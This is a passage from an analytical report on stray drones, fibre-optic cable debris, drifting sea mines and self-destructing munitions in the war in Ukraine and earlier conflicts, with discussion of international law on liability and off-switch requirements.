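Spoofing defeats an area limit that relies on satellite navigation alone. A designer could make the drone compare the satellite position with its own estimate and break off the attack if the two differ too much. But a drone attacking a Russian port may fly through interference for much of the route, so a cautious setting would stop many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which Ukraine has little reason to accept. A drone that breaks off would also come down somewhere, probably in Russia, with a warhead on board. The check would therefore protect Latvians partly by moving the danger to civilians in Russian villages.

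Neighbouring countries could help stop a stray drone if it had a satellite link. Latvian radar operators, for example, might notice the drone and alert Ukraine, which could send an abort command once it had left the jammed area. At 150 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 16 minutes to fly the 40 kilometres from the border to Rēzekne. That might be enough time if there were a dedicated telephone line and people ready to answer it. However, a drone would reach Auvere less than a minute after crossing the border. The arrangement also depends on detecting the drone, and Lithuanian radar missed the one that crashed in Lithuania on 23 March.

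Safeguards are more likely to help after a drone has come down. Two drones came down in south-eastern Finland on 29 March. One, a Ukrainian AN-196, still had an unexploded warhead, which the authorities destroyed in a controlled detonation. In Latvia, allied jets shot down a Ukrainian drone before 5 a.m. on 14 August. Searchers found the wreckage that evening and finished destroying the potentially explosive parts at 10:10 the next morning (Latvian Ministry of Defence, *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality*, 2026). For more than a day, anyone walking there could have come across them. If its mechanism survived the crash, a self-neutralising warhead would have reduced that danger without making the drone any less useful to Ukraine.

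A rule limited to autonomous weapons would not require any of this for most stray drones. As far as anyone has shown, the drones that hit Auvere, Rēzekne and Galați only navigated by themselves, so the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon would not cover them.

### Jets, warnings and concrete

The countries beneath the drones could not control them, so they tried to find them and shoot them down. Lithuania had already committed €500 million to improving its detection of airspace threats by 2030, according to OSW. Latvia sent mobile interceptor units to its eastern border (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Latvia sends mobile intercept units to Russian border*). Ukraine promised to send specialists to Romania and the Baltic states.

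Drones that are detected are not always intercepted. Romanian radar followed the Galați drone to the southern part of the city before it hit the roof, according to Marica in *Ukraine war*. NATO pilots over Latvia may fire only if they have identified the target by sight and are certain they will not endanger civilians. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia, the first shootdown in the Baltic states. But on 11 November, when at least four drones strayed into the region, jets over Lithuania tried twice to bring one down and failed (Vivdych 2026, *Drones hit Ust-Luga port near NATO’s border*). Falling debris can also be dangerous. When an F-16 downed a Russian Shahed over Romania, pieces of it were found on a road, according to Radio Svoboda's *Збитий винищувачем F-16 у Румунії дрон виявився російським «Шахедом»*.

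Authorities also send warnings to mobile phones, but in the Rēzekne case some arrived about an hour after people had heard drones overhead, according to a text circulated by the EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament. The dispute over the handling of stray drones brought down Latvia's government within days, although the material damage had been minimal.

The owner of the Rēzekne depot said the damage was minor and insured, but decided not to reopen because it could not guarantee its employees' safety (BB.lv, *The oil depot in Rezekne affected by drone strikes will not resume*, 2026). After a drone hit the Auvere power plant, Estonia's grid operator planned to put concrete barriers around key equipment (Jegelevicius, *Estonia to fortify grid with concrete shielding after drone hits power plant*, 2026). Estonian utilities also plan drone defences, and Voltri (*Cyber and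 drone defenses*, 2026) expects customers to pay for the extra security through their bills.

### Who is answerable

Romania has a fairly simple case against Russia, which launched the drone that hit Galați. Romania's foreign ministry called the flight a serious violation of international law. Responsibility is less clear for a Ukrainian drone that Russia diverted into Latvia, because Ukraine, Russia or both might be responsible.

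Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* examines Russia's legal responsibility for the incursions. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches an obligation. The jamming or spoofing is attributable to Russia because Russian forces almost certainly did it. Causing the drones to enter Latvian airspace breached Latvia's sovereignty, whether or not Russia intended it. Russia cannot plead necessity or self-defence, because its own unlawful attack on Ukraine created the situation. The article also finds that Russia probably breached neutrality law even if the diversion was unintended, because Russia had seen from the March crashes what could happen.

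Whether Russia used force against Latvia depends partly on intent. According to the article, force "against" a state implies some purpose, though knowingly ignoring an obvious risk could be enough. States have generally not treated stray munitions as a use of force. Without this restraint, a navigation error could become grounds for a much larger war. Latvia similarly declined to request formal NATO consultations, although Poland had requested them after the September 2025 incursion.

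The article does not assess Ukraine's responsibility, but much of its reasoning about sovereignty would apply. Ukraine launched the drones, and they entered Latvia without permission. Its best defence is probably *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond a state's control. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which restate much of the customary law, a state cannot use this defence if it assumed the risk. Latvia could argue that Ukraine assumed the risk by continuing to send drones along routes near the border after March. Ukraine could reply that it was defending itself and that Russia had chosen to interfere. Even if the defence succeeded, Ukraine might still owe compensation for material loss.

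Latvia summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires to protest, and Braže said that Ukraine had not violated anything. Ukraine apologised to Estonia and the other Baltic countries for the incidents. No government is publicly known to have claimed compensation from another over Auvere, Rēzekne or Galați. An insurer is covering the depot, and Romina Gingașu, the wife of an Italian billionaire, is to give the Galați family a new flat (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Family displaced by Russian drone crash to receive new apartment*).

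A liability rule could make payment less dependent on goodwill. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage the object does on the ground, regardless of fault. A similar rule for armed drones would let the depot's owner recover its losses through Latvia without first establishing who was responsible for any jamming. Ukraine might then seek the money from Russia, but would be unlikely to get it. Someone would still have to identify the drone, which Estonia could not do after seven months. The 1996 mines treaty requires new mines to be marked with their country of origin and a serial or lot number. Putting similar markings on a drone part likely to survive an explosion would cost very little.

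## Fibre-optic cable, batteries and wreckage left by drones in Ukraine

The drones that hit Auvere and Rēzekne probably went astray because somebody interfered with their satellite navigation. For flights of up to about 50 kilometres, both armies in Ukraine can control drones through optical fibre instead of radio. The drone carries a spool of fibre about a quarter of a millimetre thick and unwinds it as it flies. Light in the fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Because neither end transmits by radio, jammers cannot block the link and radio detectors cannot pick it up. The pilot can therefore still call off the attack, which nobody could do in Zaporizhzhia, but every flight leaves kilometres of fibre behind.

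### A link with its own weak points

Russia and Ukraine first used fibre-optic drones in late 2023, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*. According to Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, large-scale use began in August 2024, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. By May 2026, 90% of the drones Russia used for attacks in one part of the Kharkiv region flew on cables, some of them 50 kilometres long, according to a Ukrainian drone operator there (Gwara Media, 2026, *Russians expand area for using fiber-optic drones in Kharkiv oblast in 2026*).

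Shellfire, bad weather and other drones can cut the fibre, although jamming cannot. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) describes a 150-metre fence of spinning barbed wire meant to snag and sever it. *Systematic Framework for Rapid Assessment of Emerging Technological Contamination* (2026), by the Ukrainian activists Lyudmyla and Oleksii Antypenko, cites a drone trainer who put the success rate of fibre-optic drones at 40–50% at best, even for skilled pilots. Experienced pilots of radio-controlled drones managed 70–80%. When the fibre snaps, the pilot loses the video feed and the ability to abort, and the drone probably crashes with its explosive on board.

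A pilot chooses the target for these drones, so they are not autonomous weapons, but the pilot may not want to spare anyone. A United Nations report in early 2025 called short-range drones the deadliest threat to civilians in Ukraine, according to NPR's *Fiber-optic drones are leaving miles of plastic trash along Ukraine's front lines* (2025). Many of those drones had a pilot watching live video.

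### Millions of kilometres

The Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British organisation that studies the environmental damage of wars, published an early assessment by Leon Moreland in May 2025. Moreland wrote that a spool typically holds 5 to 20 kilometres of fibre. Nobody has measured how much now lies along the front, so every total is an estimate.

A simple one starts from the number of drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Glass cobwebs in the fields* (2026) drew on public supply figures to conclude that the two armies together use at least 100,000 fibre-optic drones a month, with spools that can exceed 10 kilometres. The whole spool ends up on the ground, whether it unwinds or falls with the drone. So, at 10 kilometres each:

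*100,000 drones a month × 12 months × 10 kilometres = 12 million kilometres a year*

That would go round the Earth 300 times. With 20-kilometre spools, it would be 24 million kilometres.

Other estimates are both lower and higher. The Observatory estimated that Russia alone needed at least 6 million kilometres in 2025, according to Meduza's *Fiber-optic cables used to guide drones are blanketing Ukraine’s front line* (2026). Trade figures are much higher. The Insider's *Russian imports of optical fiber used to control drones jumped tenfold* puts Russia's consumption in 2025 at 60 million kilometres, while Kyiv Post gives 50–60 million for Russia and Ukraine combined. Both totals presumably include fibre for telephone and internet networks. But Russia's share of world output had never exceeded 1% before 2025, when it reached 10.5%. Drones are the obvious explanation for much of that increase,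 so the estimate of 12 million kilometres may be several times too low.

The most widely quoted estimate, repeated in news reports, is the Antypenkos' calculation that the two armies left 13,080 tonnes of cable in 2024 and 2025. It is probably far too high. Their estimate of the cable's length, 10.9 million kilometres, is reasonable, but they assumed that each kilometre weighs 1.2 kilograms. A 10-kilometre spool would then weigh 12 kilograms, more than most small attack drones can lift. The same paper lists one Russian model with a 1-kilogram spool and a range of 15 kilometres, or about 67 grams per kilometre. Solid acrylic thread a quarter of a millimetre thick would weigh about 58 grams per kilometre, so the lower figure is physically plausible. At 67 grams per kilometre, the total would be about 730 tonnes.

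The paper also gives a lower estimate of 4,176 tonnes, based on the Observatory's figure of 2,900 kilometres of cable per kilometre of front, but this is also too high because it uses the same incorrect cable weight. With the corrected weight, the 12 million kilometres in the calculation above come to about 800 tonnes a year.

### Glass or plastic

The fibre's effect on soil depends on its material, which early researchers probably got wrong. Moreland reasoned that armies would prefer plastic fibre because it is lighter and less brittle than glass. He therefore warned that the cables could persist for more than 600 years and release PFAS, a family of very long-lasting fluorine compounds, from their outer layer. The Antypenkos assumed the same composition and calculated that the cable contained 523 tonnes of PFAS-bearing material.

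Later reports indicate that the fibre is glass. Ukrainska Pravda describes a thin glass strand, often with a protective polymer sheath, and The Insider quotes Chinese prices for G.652D, the standard glass fibre of telephone networks. The drones' range is even stronger evidence, because acrylic fibre absorbs so much light that a drone 20 kilometres away would receive no signal through it. Engineers normally use acrylic fibre over tens of metres, or a few hundred at most.

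Standard telecoms fibre has a glass core surrounded by a second layer of glass, so it doesn't need the fluorine-based layer that the PFAS estimate assumes. Its plastic coating makes up about three-quarters of its volume, so microplastics remain a reasonable concern. The published forecast is too inconsistent to be much help. The Antypenkos' summary projects 130 tonnes of microplastic a year, but the figures in the body of the paper add up to about 0.26 tonnes, roughly 500 times less. Laboratory tests on cable recovered from several places, which the Antypenkos also recommend, could show what it is made of.

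Glass in the cable will outlast any plastic, but it may break into short, sharp pieces. Oleksii Vasyliuk, a Ukrainian ecologist, told Meduza that people could remove the cable fairly easily before it crumbled, but that the chances of removing it afterwards would be practically zero. Explosions, ploughs and cable-cutting fences all make it crumble sooner.

### Birds, fields and clearance crews

The best-documented harm is to birds. In January 2026, Ukrainian drone operators found an owl hanging between two trees near Lyman, tangled in fibre, and cut it free. Other soldiers had rescued a sparrowhawk two months earlier. Vasyliuk said owls make up the overwhelming majority of documented cases. In *Fiber-optic web* (Pavlyi, 2026), Maxim Soroka, an environmental safety expert, mentions deer with fibre wrapped round their antlers. He thinks an adult deer or wolf could escape from a few strands but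 might die of exhaustion in a thick tangle.

These cases show that the fibre traps animals, but nobody knows how many. Soldiers post videos of the birds they rescue, but birds that die deep in mined forests go unrecorded. Birds also get caught in the anti-drone nets that both sides hang over roads.

Some birds have built nests with the fibre. Near the front, Yuriy Kokhan photographed a nest with fibre wound inside it, and the picture later inspired art and Russian disinformation (Palmer, *Birds in Ukraine are building nests from drone cable*, 2026). Kyiv's War Museum has two such nests and is sending one to the Netherlands, where the biologist Auke-Florian Hiemstra will look for DNA to identify the builder. Hiemstra told Reuters that the fibre might entangle birds but might also strengthen their nests (Dunya News, *Bird nests of fibre-optic cables show war's impact on Ukraine*, 2026).

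Agricultural experts are less worried than ecologists. Soroka expects little effect on crops, especially those harvested above ground, and Oleksandr Vinyukov, who heads an agricultural research station in Donetsk, agrees. Vasyliuk will not yet call the cable harmless, because harvesters could mix fibre dust into wheat or maize. Pavlyi notes that German research on other microplastics found that they affect soil much as drought does. All of them are reasoning from other materials, since no one can run field trials on land under fire. The head of Ukraine's agribusiness association told Ukrainska Pravda that farmers are unlikely to return to the contaminated land within ten years anyway.

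Fibre-optic cable will complicate the work of clearance crews. Edward Crowther, a mine action specialist at the United Nations Development Programme, told Ukrainska Pravda that a strand in the grass may be tangled with ammunition or attached to an unexploded drone, so pulling it could set off an explosion. The cable also looks like a tripwire, so crews will have to check every strand. They normally remove vegetation before they search the soil, but they can't simply rip out grass with fibre running through it. Metal detectors won't find buried glass fibre, loose strands can jam clearance machines, and survey drones may fly into fibre hanging between trees.

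This is still mostly a forecast. In early 2026 the emergency service in the Donetsk region reported finding no cable in the areas its ordnance teams had surveyed, presumably because the teams work well behind the front. The Antypenkos guess that crews could eventually reach 20–40% of the material, and estimate that processing it would cost €2,000–5,500 per tonne. Processing a whole year's cable would cost at most about €4.4 million, but collecting it from mined fields would surely cost far more.

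### Batteries, circuit boards and explosive

Vinyukov considers the lithium batteries a greater danger to farmland than the fibre. Drones with radio links carry them too, so the quantity depends on the whole drone fleet. Ukraine alone could build 4 million drones a year by November 2025. Assuming each carried half a kilogram of battery, the total would be 2,000 tonnes a year, well over twice the weight of the cable. Lithium would be only one or two per cent of that. The rest includes nickel, cobalt, manganese and copper, depending on the battery type, and a flammable solvent. Circuit boards add more copper, solder and flame retardants, and the frames are mostly plastic or carbon fibre. Eugene Simonov, an ecologist who works with Vasyliuk, told Meduza that nobody has yet studied how much toxic material each drone model contains.

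How much a warhead pollutes depends mostly on whether it exploded properly. Common military explosives such as TNT and RDX are toxic, and RDX moves easily through soil into groundwater. Soil studies on North American firing ranges found that a complete detonation consumes nearly all of the explosive, while a partial one can scatter a sizeable share of it as lumps and dust. A dud keeps all its explosive inside until the casing corrodes or cracks.

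Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 drones a month each carry a kilogram of explosive, and one in five fails to explode. If a clean detonation leaves a ten-thousandth of the charge unexploded, the 80,000 drones that detonate would leave a total of 8 kilograms of explosive, compared with 20 tonnes from the 20,000 duds.

Self-destruction would therefore remove most of the explosive pollution and the danger to anyone who finds the drone. But it could start a fire, and it would break up a battery and several circuit boards that a clearance worker might otherwise have removed whole. It would also leave the cable where it was. A weak or damaged self-destruction charge might detonate the explosive only partially, which removes the blast hazard but spreads explosive over the ground. Self-neutralisation keeps the wreck whole but leaves the full charge to leak unless someone collects it. For pollution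 alone, a complete detonation in an empty field is probably better where clearance is years away, while self-neutralisation is probably better where a crew can come within weeks.

### Next to the artillery

Artillery leaves far more material behind. In early 2024, NATO officials estimated that Russia was firing about 10,000 shells a day. A heavy shell weighs about 40 kilograms, most of it steel. These are rough estimates, but the gap is too wide for better data to close:

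| Residue | Basis | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre from both armies | 12 million km at 67 g per km | 800 |
| Batteries from Ukraine's drones | 4 million drones at 0.5 kg | 2,000 |
| Shells fired by Russia | 10,000 a day at 40 kg | 146,000 |

The cable that drones use in a year weighs as much as the shells Russia fires in two days. The difference is smaller for explosive. Russian artillery would use some 26,000 tonnes a year at about 7 kilograms per shell, while Ukraine's drones would use 4,000 tonnes if each carried a kilogram, though many carry only a camera. Drones may be catching up with artillery. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that its drone forces had struck almost 180,000 verified targets in May 2026, 27% more than in April (Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 11, 2026* (2026)).

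Where drones replace shells, they may reduce pollution. If three drones weighing 5 kilograms each do the work of twenty shells, they leave 15 kilograms of waste instead of 800. But weight is a poor guide to some kinds of harm. Fibre-optic cable can stretch for 10 kilometres and snare animals such as owls. Even so, Pavlyi concludes that munitions and landmines have done far more environmental harm than fibre. According to *The environmental health impacts of Russia’s war on Ukraine*, the war has caused more than $56.4 billion in environmental damage.

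### Many small deposits and the law

Article 35(3) of Additional Protocol I prohibits methods or means of warfare that are intended, or may be expected, to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". Because the text joins the three adjectives with "and", the damage must be all three. Article 55 repeats the prohibition, links it to the health or survival of the population, and adds a duty to take care.

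The fibre could well meet two of the three conditions in Article 35(3), which covers damage that is widespread, long-term and severe. The Antypenkos put the affected area at 40,000–65,000 square kilometres. The treaty does not define "widespread", but the countries that negotiated a separate convention on environmental modification in the same decade took the word to mean several hundred square kilometres. Many of the negotiators of Article 35(3) understood "long-term" as decades, and glass will last that long. Severity is the hardest condition to meet, because lawyers usually take it to mean something closer to the collapse of an ecosystem, and dead owls and possible effects on soil fall well short of that.

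The legal outcome also depends on whether flights are judged singly or together. The rule of proportionality applies to each attack separately and will practically never forbid the cable, because an attack leaves less than a kilogram of fibre and may destroy a tank. Article 35(3) is better suited because it refers to "methods or means of warfare", so a court could treat cable-guided attack as a single method and add up its effects. Each army could still be held responsible only for its own share, which would be hard to determine because fibre from both sides hangs in the same trees and much of it comes from Chinese factories. The Antypenkos attribute about 73% to Russia, but that estimate depends on production figures from a Russian state news agency and an assumed 200,000 Russian drones in 2024. By comparison, one leading developer said in September 2024 that its model had flown nearly 1,000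 times.

The phrase "may be expected" could make the rule stricter over time. A commander in 2024 had no reason to expect lasting harm from fibre-optic cable. If field studies find that it seriously damages soil or a threatened species, commanders who keep using it will have reason to expect that damage.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted 27 principles in 2022 on protecting the environment in relation to armed conflicts. They are not a treaty, and they bind states only where they restate existing law. Principle 13 repeats the three-part threshold. Principle 26 is more useful here because it has no such threshold. Under it, parties to a conflict should seek to remove or make harmless "toxic or other hazardous remnants of war" that damage the environment or risk doing so. Fibre that strangles birds and hides live munitions is arguably hazardous,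 even though the existing treaty duty to clear explosive remnants would not cover it. But each party is responsible only for remnants under its own jurisdiction or control, so Ukraine would have to collect Russian cable from Ukrainian fields.

Any claim would also need evidence. The Environmental Law Institute's *Preventing Environmental Exploitation in Armed Conflict* describes how Ukraine documents environmental damage with satellites, low-flying drones and verified social media posts. Satellites, however, cannot detect a single thread a quarter of a millimetre thick. A duty to record how many cable drones each unit flew, and from where, would help both claimants and clearance crews. Armies already track the spools they issue. Valentyn Shcherbyna of a Ukrainian environmentalists' association wants monitoring to begin now, and his association proposes that Ukraine officially recognise the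 fibre as a separate type of war contamination.

### What would replace the cable

Banning the cable would probably push armies towards autonomous drones, because they would still need to get past jammers. The cable is already in short supply. A Ukrainian soldier wrote in May 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from $300 to $2,500 and that cable drones were less common than before. Data centres are competing for the same fibre. Roy Gardiner, an analyst at a group that supports Ukraine's defence industry, told 404 Media that as cable drones become scarcer, armies will move faster towards at least partly autonomous control.

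Autonomous drones leave no cable behind, but they also have no pilot who can see a cyclist and turn away. On present evidence, keeping a pilot is worth the small harm done by the cable, which leaves less than a kilogram of glass and plastic per flight. An environmental rule that made cable harder to use without also restricting autonomous attack would probably do more harm than good.

A satellite link avoids the choice, at least for now. Gardiner said that Ukraine has expanded its use of Starlink on attack drones, that Russia cannot practically jam it, and that the antenna costs less than the longest spools of cable. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* makes the same price comparison. The pilot keeps control and the drone leaves no cable, though its wreckage contains one more circuit board. But the link works only as long as SpaceX,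 the American company that runs the satellites, allows it.

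## Drifting mines and spent torpedoes: the Hague rule of 1907

Governments agreed Convention VIII at The Hague in October 1907. Since 1910 it has required some sea mines and torpedoes to have an off-switch, which no treaty requires of drones. The convention deals with automatic contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them and so count as autonomous weapons.

### Three prohibitions

Article 1 of the convention, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids states to:

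- lay unanchored contact mines, unless their construction makes them harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them;
- lay anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings;
- use torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

The one-hour limit gives a fleeing warship time to drop mines behind it and escape, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop of legal experts. After that, the mine mainly endangers other people. In a current of one kilometre an hour, a mine that becomes harmless after an hour drifts one kilometre while live, but one that stays live for a month drifts about 700. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, presumably because a loose mine no longer guards the place where it was laid.

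The convention does not define "harmless". A mine could blow itself up, disable its trigger or sink, and a sunken mine may still have its explosive inside when a trawler nets it.

It is also unclear whether a single failure breaks the rules. The rule for unanchored mines covers how they are built, so a state that fitted a sound mechanism has complied even if one mine fails. The rules for anchored mines and torpedoes cover what the weapon does, so on a literal reading, one anchored mine that broke loose and stayed live would prove a breach. The delegates probably did not mean to be that strict. Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences* (1908) records that their committee had adopted the principle that every anchored mine should be "so constructed" as to become harmless when it breaks loose.

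### Mines adrift off China

The rules were a response to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Russia and Japan laid some 3,000 to 5,000 mines around Port Arthur, a Russian-held harbour on the Chinese coast, according to a navy memorandum enclosed with the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906). The mooring chains rusted or wore through, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke near the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout might see it in calm weather, but if it broke near the seabed, the weight of the chain kept the mine hidden below the surface.

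Ships reported 100 to 150 mines adrift, which the memorandum took to be a small percentage of the real number. It lists 19 ships destroyed by drifting mines, at least three of them in 1906, after the war. In September 1905, a steamer off the Shandong coast was following the course an American squadron had taken an hour earlier when it hit a mine. It sank in ten minutes, and 16 people died. *The Peace Conference* (1907), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, says that China, which had been neutral, told the 1907 conference that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors.

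The American secretary of state did not think it was enough to make warring states pay for the damage, because nobody could establish whose mine had caused it. Estonian prosecutors had much the same difficulty with the Auvere drone 120 years later. The secretary concluded that the state using the mines had to improve them. The US Navy was confident that manufacturers could make anchored mines that became harmless on breaking loose. The Navy wanted to ban unanchored mines altogether, because it expected states to disagree about what a "limited time" meant. The conference avoided that dispute by setting the limit at one hour.

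### What the delegates left open

The committee spent nine weeks on mines. Hull reports that Britain, the United States and Japan wanted stricter rules, while German delegates said the proposals would cripple small fleets. Each side's position suited its navy. Britain had the most shipping to lose, and mines are a cheap way for a weaker navy to keep a stronger one away.

The main failure concerned where states could lay anchored mines. The British delegate, Sir Ernest Satow, complained that the convention set no limits on this, even on the high seas. The German delegate, Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, replied that the law should contain only rules that navies could obey even in exceptional circumstances, because rules they had to break would weaken respect for the law. He trusted naval officers' conscience and good sense to prevent abuses.

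The delegates agreed in Article 2 to forbid mining an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object" of intercepting merchant ships. A navy can nearly always evade this ban by naming a second purpose. Even so, France and Germany entered reservations to the article.

Six delegations, including Russia and Turkey, reserved their votes on the one-hour rule. Russia's reservation is hard to interpret, because The Spectator (1907) had reported a few weeks earlier that Russia and Japan wanted to prohibit unanchored mines entirely. Turkey said it could not commit to "improvements that are not yet universally known".

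States that did not yet have compliant mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. An anchored mine that stays on its mooring can remain live for years, but the parties promised only to "do their utmost" to make such mines harmless within an unspecified time. They also had to warn shipowners of mines they no longer watched, but only once "military exigencies" allowed. The convention did not require states to test their mines' mechanisms, publish the results or admit inspectors. It also set no acceptable failure rate, unlike the 1996 mines treaty, which sets one for some land mines.

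Article 7 is probably the most damaging provision, because it makes the convention apply only if every state fighting in the war is a party. If one state is not, the convention does not bind any of the others.

### Two world wars

Russia had never joined the convention, so it did not strictly apply to the First World War. Britain invoked it anyway. On 23 August 1914 the Admiralty accused Germany of scattering mines on ordinary trade routes and said the mines did not become harmless as the convention required, according to *The Use of Submarine Mines*. This was one side's accusation in wartime, but it shows that a navy would use the convention as a standard even when it wasn't legally binding.

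The parties had agreed to reopen the subject six months before the convention's first seven years ended. That date fell in July 1916, during the First World War, and the peace conference that was supposed to revise the rules never met.

In the Second World War, Poland's absence from the list of parties had the same effect as Russia's in the First. Germany also began laying magnetic mines in 1939. These react to a ship's magnetic field without touching the ship, so the words "contact mines" do not cover them. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, concluded that the mining campaigns of both wars had amply shown that the 1907 controls were insufficient.

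### The Black Sea since 2022

Six countries neutralised 161 mines in the Black Sea between Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and October 2026, according to Romanian defence ministry figures in РБК-Україна's *У Чорному морі з початку війни знешкоджено понад 160 хв* (2026). Ukraine dealt with 133, Türkiye with 11, Romania with 9, Bulgaria with 6, and Georgia and Russia with one each. The total was 156 in early June, so navies are still finding about one a month.

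Four of those countries are not at war, so most of the 27 mines counted there had presumably drifted in. The count does not measure how often the off-switch failed, because navies blow up disabled mines along with live ones.

The explosions are better evidence that some mines stayed live. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, lists the main incidents. The Estonian cargo ship Helt sank near Odesa on 3 March 2022, allegedly after a floating mine hit it at anchor. On 8 September 2022, a mine that had apparently broken its mooring damaged a Romanian minesweeper near the Romanian coast. In the autumn of 2023, explosions attributed to mines damaged at least three neutral merchant ships. Mines have also killed people on beaches, according to a kv.com.ua report about the Ukrainian navy destroying a mine near Odesa. The navy said storms and currents had torn anchored mines loose.

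Russia and Ukraine blame each other for the drifting mines. In March 2022, Russia's security service said that hundreds of Ukrainian mines had broken away from their cables near Ukrainian ports. Ukraine's foreign ministry replied that Russia was setting mines adrift to discredit Ukraine. The ministry has also said that Russia seized Ukrainian mines in Crimea in 2014. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, warned ships about the mines without saying who had laid them.

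A mine's type does not show whether Russia or Ukraine laid it, because both navies inherited Soviet weapons. On 3 June 2026, an anti-landing mine turned up on a Romanian beach between the resorts of Vama Veche and 2 Mai, and navy divers destroyed it within three hours of the emergency call. Reuters reported that it was of a Russian type and that the ministry had not specified its age.

Colonel Leonid Zaliubovsky, the head of the Ukrainian navy's legal branch, says that Ukraine anchored its mines around key ports, released none to float freely and notified Russia. Plotnikov writes that no Ukrainian mine has ever hit a commercial ship in Ukrainian waters. But he also writes that nobody has established whose mines hit the damaged ships. If so, nobody can yet know whether his first claim is true. He says it is also unknown whether those mines had a mechanism to make them harmless when they broke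 loose.

Russian drones are now a greater danger than mines to merchant crews in the Black Sea. Lister and Kourdi (2026) reported in *Russian drone attacks turn the Black Sea into the world's deadliest waterway* that drones hit at least a dozen merchant ships there within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. Those attacks were deliberate, so off-switches would not have prevented them.

### Whether the convention binds anyone there

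Romania is the only one of the six Black Sea countries that is a party to the 1907 convention, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*). Bulgaria and Türkiye signed but never ratified it. Russia, Ukraine and Georgia are not listed.

The Soviet government made this less clear in 1955, when it told the Netherlands that it recognised the Hague conventions and listed the one on mines among them. Ukraine confirmed in 2015 that it had inherited whatever the Soviet Union had recognised, and Ukrainian military manuals cite the convention. Zaliubovsky nevertheless says that Ukraine is not a party. Under Article 7, Ukraine's position hardly affects whether the treaty applies unless Russia is also a party.

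That leaves customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. According to the Chatham House summary, the convention has become customary. Plotnikov doubts this, partly because few states joined and partly because Article 7 expressly limits the convention to its parties. He accepts that the principles behind it, such as the duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, are customary. In *Beyond Hague VIII*, Letts (2014) identifies a more specific principle, that states must keep some control over their mines or be able to make them safe if they lose it. A state that let live mines drift into shipping lanes would breach that principle, but the principle does not impose the convention's one-hour deadline.

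### Explosive boats adrift

In late 2025, Romania's defence ministry announced that the navy had blown up an unmanned boat found drifting in the Black Sea. 112.ua identified it as a Sea Baby, a remote-controlled type that Ukraine packs with explosives to attack Russian ships. In August 2026, Romanian divers destroyed two aerial drones that were floating near an offshore gas project and may have carried explosives.

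A lawyer could argue that the 1907 convention does not cover the Sea Baby. The convention names contact mines and torpedoes, and a boat that a pilot steers by video is more like a small warship than either. If only the pilot can set off the charge, the boat isn't an automatic weapon. The Chatham House summary also supports a narrow reading of the law for mines that can tell targets apart. It says they should be programmed to attack only lawful targets, so they need not become inactive when they break loose. By the same reasoning, a boat with software that recognised warships could lawfully drift while armed.

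The Romanian minesweeper shows the flaw in that argument. It was a warship, so a mine that perfectly distinguished warships from merchant ships could still have hit it, even though Romania was not at war. Software that recognises a type of ship may not be able to determine whose ship it is or whether the war has ended. By the time the war ends, seawater and collisions may also have damaged the mine's sensors.

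The broader reading is based on what the weapon does. The American letter of 1906 described torpedoes as self-propelled versions of the floating mine and called for similar limits on both. An explosive boat that has lost its operator fits that description well. Plotnikov imagines a drone anchored off an enemy coast and programmed to attack any vessel resembling an enemy warship. After the war, it would threaten shipping as a mine would, and he argues that the state that placed it should have to remove it, as Article 5 requires for mines.

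The narrow reading is more faithful to the treaty's words. But the treaty does not apply to this war, so the argument is about customary law. There the broader reading is stronger, because the principle that Letts identifies does not depend on whether the explosive is self-propelled.

A modern version of the one-hour rule would suit an explosive boat better than it suited the mines of 1907. The boat has a battery, a computer and a link to its operator, so it could start a timer when the link fails and reset it if the link returns. Brief jamming would not disable the boat, and an hour is usually long enough to reconnect. Ukraine would lose some boats it might have recovered, but it would also prevent Russia from capturing them. If the boat sank itself, its explosive would still lie on the seabed, so a new rule would need to define "harmless".

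## Self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War and the 1996 limits on failure

The United States scattered nearly 118,000 self-destructing mines over Iraq and Kuwait in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before governments set failure limits for some land mines. Clearing Kuwait gave an idea of how such mines perform outside a test range.

### A timer, then a flat battery

Aircraft and artillery scatter these mines over the surface, usually in places engineers could not reach to lay them by hand. *Military Operations* (2002), a study by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes how the mines are designed to self-destruct. After coming to rest, each mine arms itself and tests its circuits. About 0.5% fail the test and blow up at once. The others stay live until something sets them off or the timer runs out, after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending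 on the setting. They begin to self-destruct at 80% of the set time, so a field of four-hour mines should start exploding after 3 hours and 12 minutes and be gone by the end of the fourth hour.

The backup is the battery. The mine needs it to fire, and it should run out for good within 120 days.

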